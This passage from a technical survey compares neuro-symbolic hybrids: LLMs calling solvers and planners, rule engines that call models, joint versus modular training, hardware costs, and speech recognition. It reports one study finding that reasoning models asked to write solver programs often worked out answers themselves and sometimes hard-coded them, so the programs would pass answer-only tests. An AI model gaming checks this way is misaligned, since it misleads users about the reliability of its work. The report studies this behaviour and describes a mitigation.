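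- **PAL** (program-aided language models) has the model write a Python program, which an interpreter runs.
- **Logic-LM** covers several kinds of formal problem, each with its own solver, and returns error messages to the model so that it can revise.
- **LINC** has the model write formulas in first-order logic, which can express statements about all or some objects. A theorem prover then determines whether the conclusion follows.
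- **SatLM** has the model state the conditions in a form close to the original wording and leaves all the steps of the solution to the solver.

PAL, using an OpenAI code-writing model, solved 72.0% of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. It solved 61.2% of GSM-Hard, which has the same problems with much larger numbers. Logic-LM improved results on several sets of reasoning problems, including questions from the US law school admission test. Deductions were more reliable with LINC than with reasoning in ordinary text, and according to *Hybrid AI Patterns* the two approaches failed on different problems.

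*When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) points out that such systems were typically tested on simple artificial sentences, which are easy to translate, or on problems that need only a few steps. Language models are also much better now. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, solves 94.6% of GSM8K problems without writing a program.

### Which problems suit a solver?

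He and Wang had GPT-4o solve the same kinds of problems by reasoning in words and by writing programs, some in Python and some in Prolog, a language for logic:

| Problems | Reasoning in words | Best result with a program |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K reversed (the answer is given and one number is missing) | 90.3% | 87.8% |
| GSM-Hard | 69.1% | 78.0% |
| Zebra puzzles, all sizes | 28.2% | 71.7% |
| Zebra puzzles, hard ones | 8.9% | 62.1% |
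| Deriving a conclusion from known facts (EntailmentBank) | 81.8% | 27.4% |

The solver helped most with Zebra puzzles. These describe a row of houses whose occupants differ in features such as name, lunch and favorite color, and the clues determine who lives where. Six houses and six features allow about 139 quadrillion (720<sup>6</sup>) arrangements. A solver tries a value, backs up when it reaches a contradiction, and tries another. GPT-4o tended to deduce one fact after another without trial and error, and it often made deductions that the clues did not support.

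Programs did worst when the problem depended on unstated knowledge. A person knows that Ben cannot attend a meeting after he leaves, but a formal version has to state that rule. EntailmentBank's sentences rely heavily on such knowledge, and GPT-4o often left it out of its programs. GPT-4o also did better reasoning in words than writing programs on GSM8K and its reversed version, where the arithmetic was easy and translating the problems into programs mainly added chances for error.

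The style of the program mattered too. Without an example, GPT-4o tended to write Python that spelled out how to find the answer, and it solved 38.1% of the Zebra puzzles. When He and Wang showed it one example in which every sentence became one constraint, it solved 71.7%. In that example, "Peter is directly left of the spaghetti eater" became *p* = *s* − 1, where *p* and *s* are their house numbers. With the same kind of example, the much smaller CodeLlama-13B solved 35.2%, more than GPT-4o solved when working in words.

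A system can also choose a solver to suit each problem. In *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (Xu, Beckmann and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o picked the right one of four solvers 98% of the time. On a mixture of five problem sets, this system solved 92.1% of the problems, while GPT-4o without a solver solved at most 75.1%. But on FOLIO, the set that required first-order logic, the solver lowered accuracy from 76.0% to 69.1%.

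With solvers, three smaller models solved only 8% to 26% of the mixture, although each could solve about half or more without them. Invalid formulas caused most of their errors. The weak models that have the most to gain from a solver's exact search are also the least able to write its input.

### Reasoning models

GPT-4o answers fairly directly. Reasoning models, trained to work through long intermediate steps, can try a value in their text and backtrack when it fails. Solvers do much the same thing, so the older comparisons may no longer hold.

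Amonkar and colleagues (2025) tested four reasoning models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, on four sets of 100 problems. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and problem set, the model did worse when it wrote a program than when it answered directly. Two models without reasoning training did worse with programs in 4 of 8 combinations.

Writing programs also didn't stop the models from doing worse on more complex problems. In 10 of 12 combinations, they solved less than half as many of the most heavily constrained problems as of the least constrained. In theory, writing programs should prevent this decline, because the text to translate grows only in proportion to the number of constraints, while the number of possible solutions can grow exponentially. Translation errors may add up, however. If a model translates each constraint with 98% accuracy and its errors are independent, it gets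 all the constraints in a 40-constraint problem right only 45% of the time.

Ali and colleagues reran Logic-LM with four small recent models and compared it with the models alone. Logic-LM did better with two of the four on Zebra puzzles and with three on law school admission questions. On Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which every character either always tells the truth or always lies, it did far worse with all four. The researchers also tried training those models, either with rewards for correct final answers or with a solver that judged each step. The ranges below run from the worst to the best of the four models:

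| Method | Zebra puzzles solved | Knights and Knaves puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 7% to 47% | 53% to 58% |
| Logic-LM | 13% to 23% | 4% to 9% |
| Training on final answers | 39% to 71% | 74% to 81% |
| Training with a solver that judges steps | 54% to 78% | 85% to 93% |

During training, the model writes each deduction both in words and as a formula. To test a formula, the solver adds its opposite to the clues. If no solution remains, the deduction is valid. The solver then checks whether the earlier deductions already implied it. In the meeting problem, *s* ≥ 15 is new information because it follows only from several sentences together. If the model then adds *s* ≥ 13, the deduction is valid but earns no credit for progress. Contradictions lower the reward. This is training coupling, and the trained model can answer without the solver. For these small models, using the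 solver in training helped far more than using it to answer problems.

Larger reasoning models can write the solver's language, but they often solve the problem first. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,000 attempts by three models whose full reasoning can be read. The models were told to write a program and leave the solving to it. Yet in 85% of the attempts, the model tried out or ruled out values in its reasoning, and this took up 24% of all the reasoning text. Most programs then computed the answer again from scratch.

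About 9% of the programs that ran reused something the model had already worked out. In the extreme case, a program for the Ann and Ben problem would print 15 without any search. It would pass any test that checks only the answer, but would lack the reliability a solver should provide. In 19 cases, the program printed a wrong answer that the model had already worked out. Programs that did their own search found the right answer in 32% of the 84 cases where the model's answer was wrong.

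Warnings in the instructions reduced this behavior by only about a quarter. Hiding the values worked much better. For example, the model received "T1" instead of 16:00, and the program got the real time only when it ran. The model then wrote 97% less text on solving, with no loss of accuracy. The method requires values that can be separated cleanly from the problem's structure, which is possible with a calendar but often not with a story.

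### Plans and a checker that returns errors

A solver can also check an answer that the language model proposes. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, recommend this for planning, the task of finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Their LLM-Modulo design is a loop:

1. The language model proposes a complete plan.
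2. External checkers test it, for instance by confirming that nothing is on top of a block when the plan lifts it.
3. If the plan fails, the system adds the errors to the model's next input, and the model tries again.
4. The loop ends when a plan passes or the allowed number of rounds runs out.

A sound checker never accepts an invalid plan, so any plan the loop returns is valid under the checker's description of the world. The loop may still return nothing, because it succeeds only if the model proposes a valid plan.

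Without feedback, about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked. *Hybrid AI Patterns* reports that 82% worked with feedback in one kind of task. Comparing these figures probably overstates the gain, because the 12% is an average over several kinds of task. In Blocksworld, where the goal is to restack blocks, GPT-4 solved about 35% of problems without feedback. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that feedback also did little for a version of Blocksworld with misleading names for the actions and objects.

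The checker has to be reliable. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024), accuracy rose with successive rounds of feedback from a sound checker until it leveled off, but collapsed when the language model checked its own answers. Kambhampati and colleagues explain the collapse on a task where GPT-4 had to color a graph so that connected points had different colors. GPT-4 sometimes produced a correct coloring, failed to recognize it, and went on to a wrong one.

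The wording of error messages also affects how well a model repairs its mistakes. *Hybrid AI Patterns* reports a test in which a model had to repair its own faulty rules. The first repair attempt succeeded in 5 of 10 runs when the message was "expected ';'", and in all 10 when the message explained what to change.

Newer models need less help. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o1 models, an early generation of reasoning models, proposed much better plans than their predecessors and also seemed to make better use of feedback. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, then tested language models without any tools on 360 new tasks, some with plans of more than 1,000 steps. In a second test, random strings replaced all the meaningful names:

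| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

These scores show that language models can plan. Despite the overall lead, results differed widely between groups of tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks in one group, where the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 30, but only 16 in another, where Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Conventional planners use far less computing power, often finding a plan within seconds on one processor core, and they remain clearly better at finding the shortest plan. Identifying which of the models' plans were valid still required a checker, VAL.

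### Rules that call the model

The hybrids in *Hybrid AI Patterns* reverse Logic-LM's arrangement. Rules run the process and call the model for the parts that involve language. In an intake interview, for example, the rules choose each question, one model phrases it, and another judges whether the person has answered it. The rules also determine what conclusions follow from the answers.

Handschuh and colleagues compared this design with a model that received the same rules as text and had to apply them during the conversation. The hybrid made the right decision in all 770 runs, in interviews of 4 to 96 questions. The model alone was right in at least 58 of 60 runs at each length up to 48 questions, but in only 39 of 60 at 64 questions and 31 of 60 at 96. Of its 50 errors at those two lengths, 45 were unsafe.

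The hybrid also worked with weaker models. With its reasoning switched off, the same model decided 10 of 30 conversations correctly alone and 30 of 30 in the hybrid. The hybrid also made single decisions reliably with a model of 9 billion weights that can run locally. None of the six local models tested, which had up to 70 billion weights, could do so alone.

Another test used 100 agreements in 376 documents. A model alone could answer questions about single decisions, but it got none of the six questions that required a complete list exactly right. In the hybrid, the model extracted facts from the documents and the rules compiled the lists, and it answered all ten test questions correctly. The extraction was a one-time cost of 43.6 cents, while the model alone cost 1.2 cents per question, so using the model alone would cost as much as the extraction after about 36 questions.

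In four situations, the model alone did as well or better:

- **Few rules.** Up to 48 questions, its accuracy was not measurably lower than the hybrid's.
- **Easy documents and a strong model.** In a review of five clearly written documents, the model was right in all 12 runs. It cost 0.28 cents per case instead of the hybrid's 0.72 and took a third of the time.
- **Cost as the only concern.** Providers charge less for input that a model has already processed. With this discount, the two designs cost about the same at 64 and 96 questions.
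- **A model that quotes badly.** The hybrid accepted a fact only if the model supplied an exact quotation from the document. An open model with 8 billion weights often failed to do this, so the rule rejected correct facts, and accuracy was 45% instead of 60%.

In a simulated telephone service that judged how urgently callers needed care, the language model alone was at first more accurate than the hybrid, with 274 of 280 runs correct against 243. The hybrid had recorded a reason for every judgment, which made it possible to trace all its errors to one cause. After one correction to the model that judged the answers, the hybrid was right in 278 of 280 runs, and in 199 of 200 with new callers. It was then about as accurate as the model alone and cost less per call.

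Handschuh and colleagues built the rule engine they were testing, but they fixed the designs and success criteria before the main experiments, which makes selective reporting less likely. Most of the cases were synthetic, and most tests used one family of models. The interviews compared the hybrid with a model that applied the rules from its instructions, so they don't show how well a model would do if it could write and run a program to keep track of the interview.

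### Code interpreters in agents

Many current agents can run code, and the tests with GPT-4o give some idea of what this adds. When GPT-4o was given Python but no example to follow, its score rose from 69.1% to 75.7% on GSM-Hard, which uses large numbers, but fell from 94.6% to 87.7% on GSM8K, where the model could already manage the arithmetic.

Python also did surprisingly well against dedicated solvers. In the 2025 study by Amonkar and colleagues, models got better results with ordinary Python than with code for Z3, a widely used solver designed for such problems, in 15 of 24 combinations. Models have seen far more Python in training. The drawback is that the model has to program the search itself. In a task that involved planning a day of meetings in different places, the later study by Amonkar and colleagues found that the share of reasoning models spent solving the problem themselves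 was about 20 percentage points higher when they wrote Python than when they wrote for Z3.

These experiments required a program for every problem, but an agent can decide when to write one. An agent that always chose well would get the better of the two results for each kind of problem in He and Wang's comparison. *SAT-RL* (Sun and Meel, 2026) trains models to use a solver over several exchanges. The models first imitate worked examples that include calls to the solver, then practice on artificial problems with checkable solutions, with rewards that depend partly on how they use the solver. This training substantially improved their results on logic problems, including types not in the training data.

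The benefit of tools varies widely among recent models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tests agents that write problems in PDDL, the standard language for planners. With GPT-5.4, the agents solved every task in three of four groups and more than 90% in the fourth, far more than GPT-5.4 solved alone. The smaller GPT-5-mini improved from 76.6% to 91.6%. Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% with or without the agents.

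*Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (2026) shows a clearer trend on a different task, proving properties of programs, where stronger models gained less from the symbolic stage. This stage suggests facts that might help with a proof, and it solves 75 problems before the system calls a language model. Adding it raised the total number of problems solved by 36 for a model with 8 billion weights and by 15 for GPT-OSS-20B. It added none for the larger GPT-OSS-120B, which found the same facts without it.

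## Is it better to train the parts together or to connect finished ones?

The language models in the last section could already read and write before anyone connected them to a solver. In DeepProbLog and Scallop, the network cannot recognize the symbols at first and learns to do so through the program that uses them. This joint training made sense when no existing network could recognize the symbols. General models can now recognize digits, objects and family relations when prompted, so a developer can also pass a model's output to an ordinary program without training anything.

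### Five tasks, built both ways

In May 2025, Stein and colleagues compared the two approaches on five tasks. For joint training, they used Scallop, which computes gradients through logical rules, and ISED, which samples possible symbols and runs an ordinary program on them to see which lead to the right answer. To test connecting finished parts, they prompted eleven general models with a description of the symbol to identify and two to nine examples. In the digit task, they gave the model one handwritten digit at a time, and a program added its five answers.

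| Task | Best trained system | Best prompted system | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add five handwritten digits | 97.5% (Scallop) | 86.0% (GPT-4o) | Training, by 11.5 points |
| Evaluate a handwritten formula with three digits and two operators | 96.6% (Scallop) | 71.0% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | Training, by 25.6 points |
| Name the species of a leaf | 82.3% (ISED) | 50.9% (GPT-4o) | Training, by 31.4 points |
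| Answer a question about a scene of geometric objects | 75.0% (Scallop) | 90.0% (Qwen2.5 VL, 72 billion weights) | Prompting, by 15 points |
| Work out a family relation from a short story | 40.0% (Scallop) | 79.0% (the same Qwen model) | Prompting, by 39 points |

The gap on digit sums comes from a small difference in how accurately the systems read single digits. All five digits must normally be read correctly for the sum to be right, so GPT-4o must have read about 97% of single digits correctly (0.97<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.86) and Scallop's network about 99.5%. A conventional classifier trained on labeled digits, with 99.61% accuracy on single digits, would get about 98% of the sums right. On this task, a finished network could therefore match the jointly trained one if someone had labeled the digits.

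The formulas were harder mainly because of the operators. Qwen's largest model solved only 25% of them. If it read the digits as well as it did in the sums, it recognized each operator only about 54% of the time. The prompt even included a warning that a handwritten division sign can look like a line with a dot above and below it. There are only four operators, so a small classifier trained on labeled examples might have closed much of this gap without joint training.

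### The effect of model size

Larger general models usually read the symbols better. The three sizes of Qwen2.5 VL illustrate the trend:

| Task | 3 billion weights | 7 billion | 72 billion | Best trained system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit sums | 7.5% | 59.5% | 79.0% | 97.5% |
| Formulas | 1.5% | 3.0% | 25.0% | 96.6% |
| Leaves | 21.5% | 33.5% | 39.0% | 82.3% |
| Scenes | 25.0% | 65.0% | 90.0% | 75.0% |
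| Family relations | 56.0% | 64.0% | 79.0% | 40.0% |

Stein and colleagues conclude that training specialized networks brings diminishing returns as general models grow. The results on scene questions support this well, but those on leaves support it less, because a tenfold increase in model size added only 5.5 points and left a gap of 43 points. Other models improved less consistently with size than Qwen did. Llama 3.2 got worse at leaves as it grew from 11 to 90 billion weights, and the largest InternVL model solved no formulas, although a version half its size solved 14%.

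On family relations, even the smallest Qwen model beat Scallop, so this isn't a case of prompting gradually catching up as models get larger. Prompting's largest lead over the trained system, which was on this task, is therefore partly due to Scallop's weak result.

### Noisy images

A network trained on one dataset can come to depend on that dataset's peculiarities. To test this, Stein and colleagues added 3% random noise to the images. Accuracy on formulas fell by 21 points for the trained system and by 6 for the prompted one. On leaves, it fell by 11 points for the trained system and 6 for the prompted one. The trained systems lost more but had started far ahead, so they would still have led on both tasks.

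Stein, Naik and colleagues (2025) report in *Neuro-Symbolic Programming in the Age of Foundation Models*, the conference version of the work, that Scallop did better than the prompted models on digit sums at low noise levels but worse at high ones, although the digits remained easy to see.

This is an advantage for general models, which have learned from far more varied images. It is weaker evidence against training through a program, because a small network trained on clean images with ordinary labels would probably have the same problem. Developers who expect noise often add some to the training images, which works with either kind of training.

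### Did the trained networks read the symbols correctly?

A jointly trained network can reach the right answer through the wrong symbols, so Stein and colleagues checked whether this explained the cases where training did better. Among the problems that Scallop answered correctly and the prompted Gemini model did not, Scallop's symbols were correct in none of the family problems, 14% of the scene questions and 16% of the leaf problems.

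For example, in one of the family stories, Benjamin is the uncle of Timothy, Timothy is the father of William, and William is the father of Connie. The question is how Benjamin is related to Connie. Gemini extracted all the relations correctly, but the program had no rule that led from them to an answer. Scallop's network incorrectly labeled Benjamin as Timothy's son, which would make him William's brother and Connie's uncle. The dataset also gave "uncle" as the answer, but Benjamin is actually the uncle of Connie's grandfather, a relation the task had no word for.

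The theory of reasoning shortcuts usually assumes that the program is correct. Here the program was incomplete, and training had rewarded the network for making up for what was missing. Stein and colleagues use "symbol hallucination" for both cases.

The leaf dataset has no labels for the leaf's edge, shape or texture, the three features its program uses. Stein and colleagues therefore hired ten people online and asked each 45 questions about whether Scallop's reading of a feature was right. Every question was about a leaf that Scallop had classified correctly and Gemini had not, and a feature on which their readings differed.

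| Feature | Answers that Scallop was wrong | Agreement among raters (Cohen's kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Edge | 58.8% | 0.32 |
| Shape | 60.0% | 0.34 |
| Texture | 46.7% | 0.05 |

Cohen's kappa is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. The raters hardly agreed on texture, and only small majorities rejected Scallop's readings of edges and shapes. Since the raters were also not botanists, their answers are better evidence that the features are hard to see in the photographs than that Scallop's readings were wrong.

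One folded leaf in the dataset looks oblong in the photograph, and Gemini reported it as oblong. Scallop's network called it elliptical, which is correct for the species. This suggests that the network had learned to report the typical features of the species it recognizes. It has a reason to do so, because it was trained through a decision tree from a plant database that describes species, not photographs. Such reports help identify the plant but mislead anyone who wants a description of the leaf in the picture.

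The check covered only problems where the two systems disagreed, so it does not show that most of Scallop's symbols were wrong. Scallop's network must have read nearly all the digits correctly to reach 97.5% accuracy on digit sums.

### What the comparison leaves open

The prompted models date from 2024 and early 2025, and general models have improved greatly since then. Current ones would very likely read digits and operators better, so prompting's losses on the three tasks are weak evidence of how it would do now. The datasets are also public and some are old, so the general models may have been trained on parts of them.

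But the comparison also favored prompting, because the prompted models were much larger. A network that reads handwritten digits well can have fewer than a million weights, while the largest Qwen model has 72 billion. Stein and colleagues did not start the trained systems from a large pretrained network, although training through a program allows this.

That choice makes the results hard to interpret, because the systems also differ in their networks: one has a small network that was trained on the task, and the other has a huge network that was not. A cleaner test would train the same network both ways, and the driving experiment by Marconato and colleagues came closer to this. With symbol labels in both cases, training the parts together gave action scores about three points higher than training the network first and then freezing it. It made almost no difference to how well the network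 read the symbols.

In all five tasks, people also supplied a program and a list of symbols. Stein and colleagues found that a supplied program helped even a strong general model. Gemini with a program lost less accuracy than Gemini reasoning in words as family problems needed more steps, and it was more accurate and more stable on scene questions. But when ChatGPT had to write its own program for a scene question, its code was faulty. Stein and colleagues regard choosing the symbols and writing the program as the main remaining problem, and joint training as they tested it does neither.

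### Time and programming effort

Joint training also takes more effort to set up and more computing resources to run. Sinha and colleagues built four small tasks in DeepProbLog, Scallop and DomiKnowS (a Python framework that treats rules as constraints on a network's outputs). They measured time and memory rather than accuracy.

The first task was to add two handwritten digits. The second was to say whether an image contained a red shape above a blue circle. LEFT, in which a language model turns a question into a logical formula, was also tested on this task. The third task used randomly generated stand-ins for people and places, and the system had to learn who is a real person and who works where from the truth of two compound statements. In the last task, the system learned properties of two lists of numbers, such as whether a list has a positive sum, from one label for the whole combination.

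| Training time per example, in milliseconds | DeepProbLog | Scallop | DomiKnowS | LEFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit sum | 5.84 | 6.50 | 37.72 | Not tested |
| Red shape above a blue circle | 755.13 | 13.17 | 81.02 | 6.19 |
| People and places | 20.74 | 1.50 | 14.86 | Not tested |
| Properties of lists | 5.54 | 0.95 | 77.46 | Not tested |

DeepProbLog was slightly faster than Scallop on digit sums, so the six-hour pass that Scallop's developers reported for DeepProbLog probably reflects how they ran the software. On the image question, DeepProbLog took 57 times as long as Scallop, because the program must consider every pair of objects along with their colors, shapes and positions. One pass through only 1,000 training images took nearly 13 minutes. DeepProbLog also used the most memory on three of the four tasks, including 3.8 gigabytes on the people and places task, where Scallop used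 0.3.

LEFT was the fastest on the image question, but it handles only tasks that connect language to images.

Sinha and colleagues describe the programming effort but don't measure it in hours or lines of code. DeepProbLog users must convert their raw data into logical queries themselves. DeepProbLog also cannot train on several queries at once, so the two statements in the task with people and places could not each have their own label. Scallop fits more easily into an ordinary Python program but requires some knowledge of Datalog, the logic language it extends. DomiKnowS has built-in tools for reading data and can train any symbol directly if labels for it exist, but users must list every possible query in advance. Parisa Kordjamshidi, a co-author of the paper, helped to develop DomiKnowS, so the paper's praise for its flexibility is not fully independent.

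Connecting finished parts avoids most of the work of training them together. The program can be a plain Python function because no gradient has to pass through it. But the system has to call a large model for every symbol it reads, so summing five digits takes five calls.

### Where the time goes

Connecting finished parts does not make the symbolic part cheap to run. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *REASON*, measured how six hybrids divide their time on a workstation with a powerful GPU:

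| System | What it does | Share of time in symbolic and probabilistic steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-G | Fills in text under constraints | 63.9% |
| AlphaGeometry | Proves geometry theorems | 63.8% |
| R²-Guard | Detects unsafe content | 62.7% |
| NeuroPC | Classifies inputs through a probability model | 50.5% |
| GeLaTo | Writes text that must contain given words | 36.6% |
| LINC | Translates text into logic for a theorem prover | 34.8% |

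These shares depend more on the size of the neural part than on how tightly the parts interact. LINC, which hands over finished formulas, has the lowest share, but the share for GeLaTo, which steers a language model word by word, is less than two points higher. When Wan and colleagues gave both systems a smaller language model, accuracy stayed about the same and the shares rose to 69.0% for GeLaTo and 65.5% for LINC.

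Symbolic steps are slow partly because they run poorly on GPUs. AlphaGeometry's symbolic part took 63.8% of the running time but did only 19.3% of the arithmetic. Logical inference accesses memory irregularly and branches differently from case to case, unlike the uniform matrix multiplications of a neural network. In tests, matrix multiplication reached 96.8% of the GPU's computing capacity, while logic reached 14.7%.

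Moving the symbolic steps to an ordinary processor adds another delay, because data must pass back and forth. Wan and colleagues found that these transfers took more than 15% of the time, and the delay grows with the number of exchanges. This is one practical argument for loose coupling at run time.

Their solution is REASON, a design for a small chip that sits beside the GPU. Its software turns logical formulas and probability models into the same kind of graph, removes branches that contribute little, and splits the rest into two-input steps. The chip's processors form trees that can run many of these steps at once. Removing branches cut memory use by about 32% on average and barely changed accuracy.

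Wan and colleagues report that hybrids ran about 12 times as fast with REASON as on the workstation GPU and 50 times as fast as on a small GPU for robots and other devices. The REASON figures come from a chip layout and a simulation, while the GPU figures were measured. The 12-fold gain is also hard to reconcile with the profile. If symbolic steps take 63.9% of the time, removing them would make a system only 1 / (1 − 0.639), or 2.8, times as fast, so the rest of the gain must come from elsewhere or the 12-fold figure must apply to only part of the work.

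### Pooling the answers of separate solvers

The loosest hybrid runs two complete solvers on the same problem and combines only their answers. Case and Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, tried this on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change, which is different in every puzzle, and apply it to a new grid.

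The solver AlexNot searches for a short program that reproduces the examples, without using a neural network. It changes promising programs step by step, using handwritten pattern detectors to suggest what to try. It solved 13.33% of the 120 public test puzzles at about $0.000035 per puzzle. When its answers were pooled with those of NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest, the pair scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

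*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the contest's technical report, lists NVARC's own score as 24.03%. NVARC learned from large amounts of artificial data and trains further on each new puzzle's examples before answering. ARC Prize, which runs the contest, lists the cost as $0.20 per puzzle, so adding AlexNot costs almost nothing.

The apparent gain of 7.5 points is unreliable because the scores come from different puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the live leaderboard uses a "semi-private" set of 120 puzzles, while the final ranking, where NVARC scored 24.03%, uses another 120 that no outsider has seen. A gain of 7.5 points is only about nine puzzles, and one set may have suited NVARC better.

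Pooling helps only if each solver gets some puzzles right that the other misses. Suppose NVARC had scored 24.03% and AlexNot 13.33% on the same set. Together they would solve 37.4% if they solved no puzzles in common, and about 34.2% if their successes were independent. If AlexNot solved only puzzles that NVARC also solved, the total would stay at 24.03%. The system also has to keep both answers or recognize the better one, which is easier in this contest because it allows two attempts per grid.

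The result suggests that the two solvers fail on different puzzles. Case and Danger take it as evidence that neural and symbolic methods together are better than either alone, but two neural solvers can also fail on different puzzles. Showing that the symbolic method matters would require pooling NVARC with a second neural system of about AlexNot's strength for comparison.

Better solvers have since raised scores more than pooling did. On December 4, 2026, the organizers announced that four teams had passed 85% on the private set (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). The best system, by Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%. A model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard, more than AlexNot and NVARC combined.

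### When joint training still pays

Joint training makes the most sense for a task with plenty of final answers but no labels for the symbols, and no general model that can read them. Identifying plants from their leaves came close to this in 2025. A collection of identified plants supplies the species names, but labeling the textures would be difficult because people looking at the same photograph cannot agree on them. Training through the decision tree used the species names and reached 82%, far more than any prompted model. The symbols it learned were unreliable as descriptions, so a developer who needs them as well as the species would have to check a sample.

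Another case is a small device, such as a phone or a sensor, which may have room for a digit reader with a million weights but not for a model with billions. The smallest model that Stein and colleagues prompted on digit sums was right only 7.5% of the time. Joint training is one way to get a small network, and Stein and colleagues suggest another, which is to compress a large model into a specialized one. For example, a developer could have the large model label a set of images once and then train the small network on those labels. This works only if the large model reads the symbols well.

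General models may also fail on inputs unlike anything in their training data, such as the output of a new scientific instrument. Even then, Stein and colleagues recommend fine-tuning a general model, which means continuing to train it on examples from the new task, over starting with an untrained network, because fine-tuning needs much less data. If experts can label some of the symbols, fine-tuning can use those labels directly, and the program can be connected after the model is trained. If only final answers are available, the training signal still has to pass back through the program to reach the model.

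## Where have purely learned systems replaced hybrids?

In some fields, developers have dropped the symbolic part and now rely on a neural network alone. The best-known argument that this will keep happening comes from the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*. It has four steps:

1. Computation gets exponentially cheaper, so far more of it becomes available within slightly more time than a typical research project takes.
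2. Most researchers work as if the amount were fixed. On that assumption, building in human knowledge is one of the only ways to improve a system.
3. Built-in knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off, partly because the knowledge complicates a system and makes extra computation harder to use.
4. Breakthroughs eventually come from general methods that improve with more computation, namely search and learning.

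The third step is the weakest. Sutton concedes that human knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other" and claims only that they usually do in practice. He supports this with four prominent cases (chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision), but doesn't count how often built-in knowledge has succeeded or failed.

If Sutton is right, hybrids should drop their handwritten knowledge of a subject but may keep symbolic parts such as search. Search in chess is symbolic, and Sutton's first example is the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 through massive search. AlphaZero fits the argument because it starts with only the rules of the game. Stockfish also fits, because its developers removed its handwritten evaluation but kept its search. Olympiad geometry is a counterexample so far, since a system with handwritten rules for constructions solved more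 problems than the original AlphaGeometry.

### The parts of a speech recognizer

Speech recognition is the clearest case of a neural network replacing a hybrid. Sutton describes a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, a US defense research agency. Programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical programs based on hidden Markov models. These models became the core of the hybrid that neural networks later replaced.

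Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-End Speech Recognition*, describe the parts of this hybrid. It would recognize the word "knife" as follows:

1. A program divides the recording into short overlapping frames, often one every hundredth of a second, and describes the sound in each frame with a list of numbers.
2. A neural network gives each frame a probability for each of several thousand variants of speech sounds.
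3. A hidden Markov model treats each sound as a chain of states. At each frame it can stay in a state or move to the next, so the same word can last 30 frames or 60.
4. A pronunciation dictionary lists "knife" as the sounds *n*, *ay* and *f*.
5. A language model estimates how likely each sequence of words is.
6. A search program looks for the sequence with the best combined score. It can save the strongest alternatives in a word graph, in which every path is a possible sentence, for a slower language model to score again.

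The search looks for the words *W* that maximize

P(*X* | *W*) × P(*W*)

where *X* is the recording. The language model supplies P(*W*), and the other parts supply P(*X* | *W*). For example, "night" and "knight" have the same dictionary entry, so the recording fits both equally well. If the language model considers "good night" 2,000 times as likely as "good knight", the search will choose "good night".

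Speech researchers call this design a hybrid because it joins a neural network to a hidden Markov model. It is also a hybrid of symbolic and numeric parts, since the dictionary and the search work with discrete symbols. The coupling is tight because the search uses the network's probabilities for every frame.

Lüscher, Beck and colleagues (2019), in *RWTH ASR Systems for LibriSpeech*, measured how much several of the parts contribute. LibriSpeech consists of English audiobook recordings, with 960 hours of training data and separate tests for clean and more difficult audio. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken.

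| Version of the hybrid | Errors, clean audio | Errors, difficult audio |
|---|---|---|
| Older statistical model of the sounds, no neural network | 8.4% | 23.1% |
| Neural network for the sounds | 4.4% | 10.0% |
| The same network, trained further on word graphs | 3.8% | 8.8% |
| With a neural language model | 2.6% | 5.5% |
| With another neural language model rescoring the word graph | 2.3% | 5.0% |

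Training on word graphs is a form of training coupling, because the alternatives that the search finds change what the network learns. Most of the improvement in the table came from replacing older statistical components with neural networks. The dictionary and the search remained, but learned components were already handling a growing share of the task.

### Speech recognition with one network

An end-to-end recognizer goes from sound to text with a single network and needs no pronunciation dictionary. Training it is difficult partly because nobody has marked which frames belong to which letters. A method from 2006, connectionist temporal classification, has the network output a letter or a blank for every frame. A rule merges adjacent repeats of a letter, then deletes the blanks. With "–" for a blank, the ten outputs s – – e e – e e – – become "see". Many other sequences do too, and training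 raises the total probability of all of them, much as DeepProbLog adds up the probabilities of the digit pairs that give the right sum.

Later recognizers often use an encoder, which turns the frames into vectors, and a decoder, which writes the text piece by piece. Before each piece, a mechanism called attention determines how much weight each vector gets. The network has to learn from examples that "knife" begins with a silent *k*.

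In *State-of-the-art Speech Recognition With Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2017), Chiu, Sainath and colleagues at Google trained such a network on 12,500 hours of voice searches. Its error rate was 5.6% on voice search and 4.1% on dictation, compared with 6.7% and 5.0% for Google's conventional system. The network took up 0.4 gigabytes, while the conventional system's main models took up 7.2. Both systems used a separate 80-gigabyte language model to rescore their results, so the new recognizer was not quite a single network.

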